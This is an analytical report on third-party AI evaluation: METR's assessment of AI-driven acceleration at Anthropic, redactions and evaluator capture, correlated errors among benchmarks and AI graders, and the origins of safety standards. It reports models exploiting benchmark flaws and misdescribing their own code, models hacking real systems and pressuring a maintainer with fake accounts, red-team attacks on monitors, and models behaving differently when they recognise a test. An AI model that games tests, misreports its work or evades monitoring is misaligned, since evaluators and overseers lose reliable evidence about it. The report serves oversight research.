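METR had more freedom to publish than under some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. It wrote a private report for each lab, and the lab approved which of its own non-public information could be made public. METR then wrote the public report, which the labs had no right to approve.

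METR disclosed several limits of this arrangement. A lab could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its information. Labs could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR noted this in the report only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR wrote that the need to keep good relations with the companies had influenced some of its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between labs.

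A lab's ability to leave without public notice matters most if it would do so after seeing a bad private report. The public knows that four labs stayed, but would not have heard if a fifth had left. Good news from such a process therefore deserves about as much trust as a pass from an assessor who reports only some failures. Bad news is more credible, and METR did report some, concluding that agents inside the labs could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations.

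Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good practice for any author, but it is more worrying when the author has a relationship to protect, because a claim can seem less defensible when making it would damage that relationship. METR stood by its conclusions, but readers can't judge the omitted claims for themselves.

### Eleven weeks of work on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team worked from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

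Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

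The public part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of growth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

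METR decided independently how to fit the trend and how to interpret it, so it could have contradicted Anthropic on either point. But it did not rerun the benchmarks on the unreleased models. If Anthropic had reported inflated scores for its newest models, perhaps because some benchmark questions had leaked into their training data, METR's estimate would have been too high as well.

An estimate that used models from all developers was lower, at 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

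METR put AI's share of the acceleration at roughly 80% and stressed that this was a subjective estimate. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. Brinsa reports that one staff researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said AI had led people to try many ideas they would once have skipped. In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

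Readers can't check much of the rest. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

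The redactions in the October 2025 review had been small. METR had examined their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement. It found them reasonable and thought that only the details of how the models differed were material to its assessment. The change is partly due to the subject, since competitors would like to know how a lab improves its models quickly. A lab is likely to let evaluators publish less of their evidence as they look more deeply into such matters.

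In other work inside labs, evaluators have tested systems directly. In a project published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research organisation. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. These exercises were much narrower than the eleven-week assessment, but the evaluators saw first-hand that the defences failed.

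### Tracing one claim: "not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim on 14 August. A factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

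METR later read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures for one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

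A reader of the public report could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November with the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's sentence is harder to call false. The figure of 1.97 is below 2, and Anthropic was describing how much AI sped up its research. METR's November estimate instead compares recent progress with past progress, whatever the cause. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. The true effect of AI could be larger, because the earlier period already included some help from it. The public version was at fault for leaving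 out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it.

The public had only that version for about twelve weeks. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an external review of Anthropic's report but had not. METR's correction came out of a project that depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

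The figures depend on one another as follows, with each arrow again meaning "relies on".

```
public "not yet by a factor of 2" → private estimate → Anthropic's internal data
METR's 1.97 → indicator in the private report → Anthropic's internal data
METR's 1.9 → Anthropic's benchmark scores → released and unreleased models
METR's "about twice" → METR's 1.9, interviews and redacted evidence
later forecasts → METR's "about twice"
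```

These lines form a chain with a common source, and METR checked part of it. The chain is not circular, because Anthropic's internal data did not depend on METR's conclusions. METR added the most at the second step, where it compared a public statement with the figures behind it. This comparison required access to the private report but no interaction with a model.

The public can check less than METR could. Anyone can test the released models and look for a change in the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone could have been read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models, which the public can't test, make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

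Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His agreement shows that someone who knows the company's data well did not think METR had badly misread them. It is much weaker evidence that the data are right, since he and METR were looking at the same numbers.

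Others who repeated METR's estimate dropped some of its qualifications. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary for a news story, but it leaves out that the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

Forecasters based further calculations on the estimate. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She reasoned that if the pace of progress had doubled without faster growth in computing power, Anthropic must have been improving its algorithms two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, so in her simple model the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. She raised this to perhaps 10 because new ideas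 get harder to find.

Squaring also magnifies the uncertainty in METR's figure. If better algorithms accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress, which is consistent with the upper end of Cotra's range, then a doubling of progress implies that labour sped up by a factor of 9. That factor would be about 2.6 if the true acceleration is 1.3, the low figure that would not have surprised METR, and 25 if it is 3. These estimates do not allow for ideas getting harder to find.

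Cotra called her estimate very uncertain, but noted that it agreed surprisingly well with the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported. The two figures come from different kinds of evidence, so their agreement supports both, but only weakly, because one comes from an emoji poll and the other could be anywhere from 2.6 to 25.

Mowshowitz read METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, since most of METR's best evidence was redacted. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Readers who become more confident because of evidence they haven't seen are relying entirely on METR's judgment of it.

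Anthropic has since changed its position. In early November it stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic and METR now give similar answers about the threshold, for partly different reasons.

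### Should evaluators have a desk at the lab?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a closer arrangement in an essay on 12 September 2026 that called on the industry to slow down. Each leading lab would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei wrote that the team would verify that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

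Two critics doubted that evaluators could stay impartial in such a position. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who have a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

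Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. But the staff who can explain the documents are the same people the auditors might befriend. Short visits or rotating teams might reduce that risk, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

SE Gyges objected to the choice of METR, arguing that it lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal powers, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

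Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. One of its criteria for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic. These terms address financial conflicts more directly than they address friendships between evaluators and lab staff.

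METR's November publications are some evidence against capture. Anthropic had told the public it was still below a threshold, and the evaluators said publicly that it might already have crossed it. But employee-like access had begun only shortly before the assessment ended, so it's too early to know how evaluators will behave after a year or two of working alongside lab staff.

The dispute over redaction is about who controls what the evaluators can publish. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The proposal partly addresses this objection by barring Anthropic from redacting a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Edwards remained wary and expected redactions to be "a political and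 commercial question, not a technical one".

In the November assessment, Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions it reached, including unwelcome ones, as Amodei's rule requires, but withheld most of the best evidence for them, as Chiodo feared. The rule gives little guidance on facts that are both unfavourable and proprietary, which may well include details of how quickly a lab is automating its own research.

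One remedy is for the evaluator to say publicly whether the redactions are appropriate. METR did this in October 2025 but has not always done so since. In its May 2026 review, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. In November it reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. If evaluators publicly judged each important redaction, labs would find it harder to call something proprietary merely because it is awkward.

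Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside scientists should not have to trust an evaluator's judgment on hard scientific questions. She accepts that they will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that some redaction is unavoidable. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other people can tell which evaluators are competent, and a lab gains less by choosing a friendly one.

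When publishing evidence would reveal too much, someone with legal powers could still read it in private. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then conduct a second review of the evidence behind METR's estimate without needing Anthropic's permission, although it would need its own technical advisers to understand much of it.

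## Do different evaluators make the same mistakes?

Evaluators who never read one another's reports can still make the same mistakes if they use the same public questions, testing software or AI graders. Their results can also all be wrong if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

### The same questions

Public benchmarks are sets of tasks that anyone can run. They make results comparable, but their faults affect everyone who uses them. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard and a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, both draw on a large multiple-choice test called MMLU (Kim, Garg and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). If the answer key is wrong for a question that both use, both leaderboards will mark correct answers wrong, and comparing them won't expose the mistake.

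Other faults make a model look better than it is. peralice, a writer on the forum LessWrong, found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had exploited flaws in one task of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents, to raise its score. Evaluators who looked only at the score would all have overrated the model.

Contamination is harder to repair. If a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, the model may remember answers instead of working them out. Privately written questions avoid that problem, but they may still be familiar to the model. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from June 2026, labs train their models on evaluations, and the models can learn the patterns that tests have in common.

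Different benchmarks can also omit the same risk. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A buyer couldn't judge that risk from such tests, however many the model passed.

An evaluation error sometimes comes from whoever built the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents where Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests, all built by the same evaluation partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Evaluators who buy tests from the same supplier can all receive the same misconfiguration.

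### The same software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its own tests. Sharing code saves work and lets more people look for bugs, but a default setting in shared code can hide the same behaviour from many evaluators.

A study from Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, nearly had such a blind spot. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models treat people they recognise differently. They ran Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using software built on Inspect. Claude Code normally gives the model a logged-in user's email address, but not when a program runs Claude Code without a person typing. The researchers noticed this and rebuilt the ordinary prompt. Anyone who kept the default would have tested Claude without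 the clue the study was about.

Outsiders also test a lab's models with software the lab wrote, such as Claude Code and Petri, an open-source Anthropic tool in which AI models hold test conversations with a target model and score the results. Outsiders can read and change Petri's code, but if they keep Anthropic's scenarios and scoring instructions, they will probably miss whatever Anthropic didn't think to look for. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that models have also helped debug the infrastructure for their own evaluations.

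### AI systems as graders

Evaluations now produce more text than people can read, so evaluators often have an AI model grade it. An early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), found that models' wrong answers are systematically correlated.

Kim and colleagues then measured this on a large scale by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on HELM, the average was 60%, while random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

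Using a grader from a different company helped surprisingly little. On HELM, with accuracy held constant, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. When one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher, the pair shared wrong answers about 5 points more often. The most accurate models, which evaluators would most like to use as graders, therefore tend to share the most errors.

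The team also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for the others. Each such judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company or family. This came from shared errors rather than favouritism in the usual sense, since the judge only supplied the key and never saw which model had written each answer. Other researchers have raised the separate concern that models prefer their own writing, which would inflate scores further.

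A common response is to use a panel of graders from several companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli used a standard statistical formula to convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

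k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset (1,000 items each) | Effective votes from nine judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
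| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. If the judges had been just as accurate individually but had made independent errors, the panel would have reached about 94% accuracy on the first dataset. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps between the panel's actual accuracy and what it would have reached with independent errors, even when Kohli trained them on the correct answers.

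The nine judges agreed on 319 items in the first dataset, and about one in eleven of those unanimous verdicts was wrong. If the judges had made their errors independently, the rate would have been about one in ten thousand. An evaluator who sends only disputed cases to a human will therefore miss many of the panel's errors, and should also have someone check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

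These figures come from language exercises, many of which Kohli chose because people disagree about them, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But nine judges were also worth only two independent votes when picking the better of two responses, a task closer to real grading. Earlier research found that panels beat the average single judge. This is compatible with Kohli's result, and it makes a panel a sensible choice for someone who can't tell which judge is best.

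Tests for weapons knowledge may not have the same correlation. If they did, about 52 of the 300 unsafe models in the purchasing officer's example would pass both tests, compared with 27 if the errors were unrelated.

Human-checked examples are the obvious remedy, and some evaluators use them. When AISI built an AI monitor to detect cheating, it compared the monitor's verdicts with cases that people had identified and presented the resulting counts as lower bounds. Anthropic had a harder task. After its hacking incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. A Claude reviewer might overlook bad conduct for the same reason that another Claude model engaged in it. The search found the four known incidents again, but four are too few to estimate how often the reviewer misses one.

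Human readers aren't automatically independent either, because they may rely on explanations from the model they are evaluating. When AI graders marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice skimmed the model's explanations and suspected that the graders had bugs. A closer look showed that the graders were right and the model had misdescribed its own code.

### Models that recognise a test

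Evaluators who use separate questions, software and graders could still share one source of error, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models from four families and found that it grows predictably with model size (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*). Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

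In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS cites, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions. Evaluators who search a model's answers for remarks about being tested will therefore find fewer, even as models get better at recognizing tests.

In one of AISI's later pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding it, and a model that always considers whether it is being tested may not be able to tell tests from real use. AISI is still worried about the overall trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*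 that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and several experiments suggest that it can. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers at Apollo Research, an evaluator, reduced a model's awareness of the test, and decreased when they raised it. In a small, tentative experiment, peralice told models that they were in a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for Fable 5.1, the previous version, fell only from 57% to 53%.

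OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in similar situations during real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results, and naming the wrong purpose made them worse. This may explain why peralice saw such a large effect, since that message also hinted at the purpose of the test.

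A model can also misbehave because it wrongly believes that its setting is simulated. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies gave similar results. The AISI researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

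Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better when AISI and Anthropic examined the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training or from the models noticing the test. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 doesn't settle such questions. An AI judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, but cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether that awareness made those choices better or worse.

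The purchasing officer's example shows why more evaluators may not help. A single test passed 90 of the 300 unsafe models. Suppose 60 of those 90 passed because they recognise every test and behave well during it, and the other 30 passed by chance. A second evaluator with entirely separate methods would catch most of the 30 but none of the 60. Two passes would then raise the officer's confidence that a model is safe from 88% to about 91%, and a third pass would barely change it. The earlier calculation, which assumed unrelated errors, gave 98.7% after three passes.

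Some real tests are easier to recognise than others, so the effect is unlikely to be that uniform. But *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Apollo Research and METR both encountered the problem when they reviewed Opus 4.6. Apollo Research (2026) has since warned that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations.

### Models that recognise the tester

The Transluce study, published in August 2026, tested the narrower question of whether a model's responses depend on who it thinks is asking. Zhong and colleagues presented Claude with 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known AI figures, invented people at the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. For each identity, Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chances on hard questions, grade other answers and respond to potentially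 harmful requests. The tasks were the same for every identity.

The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some individuals had larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest effects.

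The pattern extended beyond Claude. When the user was identified as Askell, 22 of 24 models from six families stated lower confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed the effect.

Many of the people models recognise are the ones who test them. If several safety researchers each evaluate a model from their own accounts, they may all see slightly more hesitant behaviour than the public does. Zhong and colleagues did not find this behaviour obviously harmful, and effects of this size would rarely reverse a conclusion. Using made-up names, as many tests do, would remove the effect but also hide any behaviour that a model shows only to particular people.

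Evaluators disagree about what to do. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right. Records of real use can show whether earlier tests were misleading, as OpenAI's comparison did, but they are available only after people have started to rely on the model.

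### The same people

Evaluators may also share acquaintances, former employers, donors and ideas about which risks matter. METR has disclosed social ties to lab staff, and Curi reports two further connections. METR examined a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An employee also left Anthropic to work at METR.

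METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has also said it takes no funding from leading labs. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a lab are well placed to evaluate its models. That is a reasonable defence of hiring them, but it doesn't show that they judge former colleagues as strictly as strangers would.

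Curi documents the personal ties but reports no finding that changed because of one. The closest evidence is METR's acknowledgement that its need for good relations with labs influenced some of its decisions, but that need had more to do with access than with friendships or marriages. METR's unwelcome findings about Anthropic in November are evidence against such an effect. Comparing separate assessments of the same model by evaluators with and without personal ties would provide better evidence.

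Some critics object to a broader connection among evaluators through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has focused heavily on severe risks from AI. A shared donor or movement is more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask than to bias their measurements, so they may leave the same risks untested. Official cooperation can have a similar effect. In May 2026 AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share findings and work together on best practice, which should improve both institutes' methods but also make them more alike.

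Elon Musk has suggested that labs in the United States and China review each other's models. Rival labs would have few friendships to protect and a strong reason to report faults. They would also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, so someone else would need to be able to repeat their tests. Curi notes that some people think the competition between the labs makes such reviews unlikely.

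## Who writes the standards, and what do certificates vouch for?

An evaluator with no ties to a lab may still judge the lab's model against a standard the lab helped write. We can see how much outsiders contributed to such standards by tracing one requirement through successive documents. Under both European and Californian rules, labs are now expected to define danger thresholds, the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Much of this requirement's history is public.

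### How danger thresholds got into the rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of a safety framework to a 2023 proposal by METR, which is an evaluator. The first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

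METR compared the twelve and found capability thresholds in nine. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Some of the nine are similar even in wording. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, in the version METR quoted, concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's concerned novices with "a basic relevant technical background". Google DeepMind's was looser, referring to "low to medium resourced actors" and to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

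The fact that nine companies have thresholds does not amount to nine independent judgments that thresholds work. Each company could read the frameworks already published, and many had made the same promise in Seoul, so the later companies may have followed the earlier ones for the same reasons as the hospitals in a cascade. METR's comparison reliably describes what companies have written, but it did not test whether any of them put the threshold in the right place.

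Labs have also described their practice through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they support, whose mandates include identifying best practices and supporting standards development. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) draws on "lessons from early adopters" and examines how the Forum's own members choose risks and set thresholds. Anyone who cites it to show that a member's thresholds are sound is citing the labs again. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) drew on discussions among member firms "and the wider biosafety community", so specialists outside the labs had some chance to correct the firms.

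The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Its Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, commits companies that sign the code to define "appropriate systemic risk tiers" in terms of what models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. Some companies had not gone this far on their own. Three of the twelve companies METR covered had no thresholds, and Microsoft had defended qualitative ones for their flexibility. According to a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the code's safety chapter went through several rounds of drafting, with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts.

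Each company still chooses its own tiers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". If the state of the art means whatever the leading labs do, this requirement puts pressure on companies that lag behind but very little on the leaders. Researchers elsewhere can raise the standard by publishing better methods, but only if somebody decides that those methods now count as the state of the art.

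The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is more explicit about where its material came from. Its findings state that major developers had already established safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". The law requires every large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches thresholds and incorporates "industry-consensus best practices".

The legislators cited the labs' practice, but not as proof that it was adequate, so this is less of a closed loop than it looks. In the same sentence, they complained that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. They also cited legislative hearings and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which surveyed research and historical cases and recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

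California legislators imposed substantial requirements on AI labs from outside. They defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so labs can't choose a more convenient definition when describing their thresholds under the law. They also banned materially false statements about such risks, protected whistleblowers and required large labs to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally. But the law does not set the capability level at which a lab must apply any safeguard.

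Legislators also dropped a requirement for annual third-party audits from 2030, the provision that would have done most to bring in outside evidence. Even those audits, described in the California Assembly's committee analysis of an earlier draft, would have checked labs against "their own safety protocols". The final law requires a lab to describe how it uses third parties and to summarise how far they were involved in assessing each new model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 includes no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI wants federal agencies to set formal standards, but it suggests that these could start from the labs' own material by identifying best practices "emerging from industry commitments".

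The last step leads back to the companies. In November 2025 METR (2025) released an updated template that any developer can use to write a safety framework. It drew mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on SB 53 and METR's own comparison of existing frameworks. With each arrow again meaning "relies on", the path looks like this:

```
early frameworks → METR's 2023 proposal
METR's comparison → early frameworks
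SB 53 → labs' practice, the California report, hearings
EU code → drafts with comments from labs and outsiders
METR's template → EU code, SB 53, METR's comparison
a new framework → METR's template
```

A company that adopted the template and then cited its framework's similarity to industry practice would be reasoning in a circle, because the template partly reproduces that practice. METR itself wrote that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not have recommended this text without the regulatory requirements.

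The reliance is circular for the general requirement to have thresholds, although outsiders made real additions along the way. It is hardly circular for the level of a threshold, because neither the code nor the law sets one. Each lab sets its own number or description, so compliance with the rules can't show that it chose well.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the emerging consensus as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". The practices that consensus supports could become looser as well as stricter. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading labs have weakened or sidestepped safety promises they had made within the past two years, and "no external standard stood in the way". If several labs loosened a practice together, a rule that refers to industry consensus would loosen too.

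### Who writes the rules for auditors

Proposals for auditing AI labs come largely from people who might do the auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that defined the four assurance levels, has 48 authors. None listed a leading lab as an affiliation, while six listed METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all evaluate models. Two worked at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and one worked at UL Solutions, a product-safety certifier.

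Some of the recommendations would bring these organisations business. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include auditing requirements in public purchasing, and to require in their contracts that labs have explicit insurance cover for AI risks. Other recommendations would constrain these organisations. The paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for cooling-off periods when people move between labs and audit firms, and for a body with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. A group writing only for its own benefit would probably have left those out. The paper also notes that listed authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

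The choice of criteria matters more than where the authors work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to evaluate a lab against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. As the history of thresholds shows, all three can contain the lab's own choices. An auditor who finds that a lab kept every promise has useful evidence of the lab's honesty and competence, but little about whether it promised enough. The paper partly guards against this by asking that auditors be free to set their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company prefers.

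The usual reply is that nobody else knows enough to write the rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law leaves labs to design their own risk management because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made a similar argument in Europe. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that they think fast-changing industry practice, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom".

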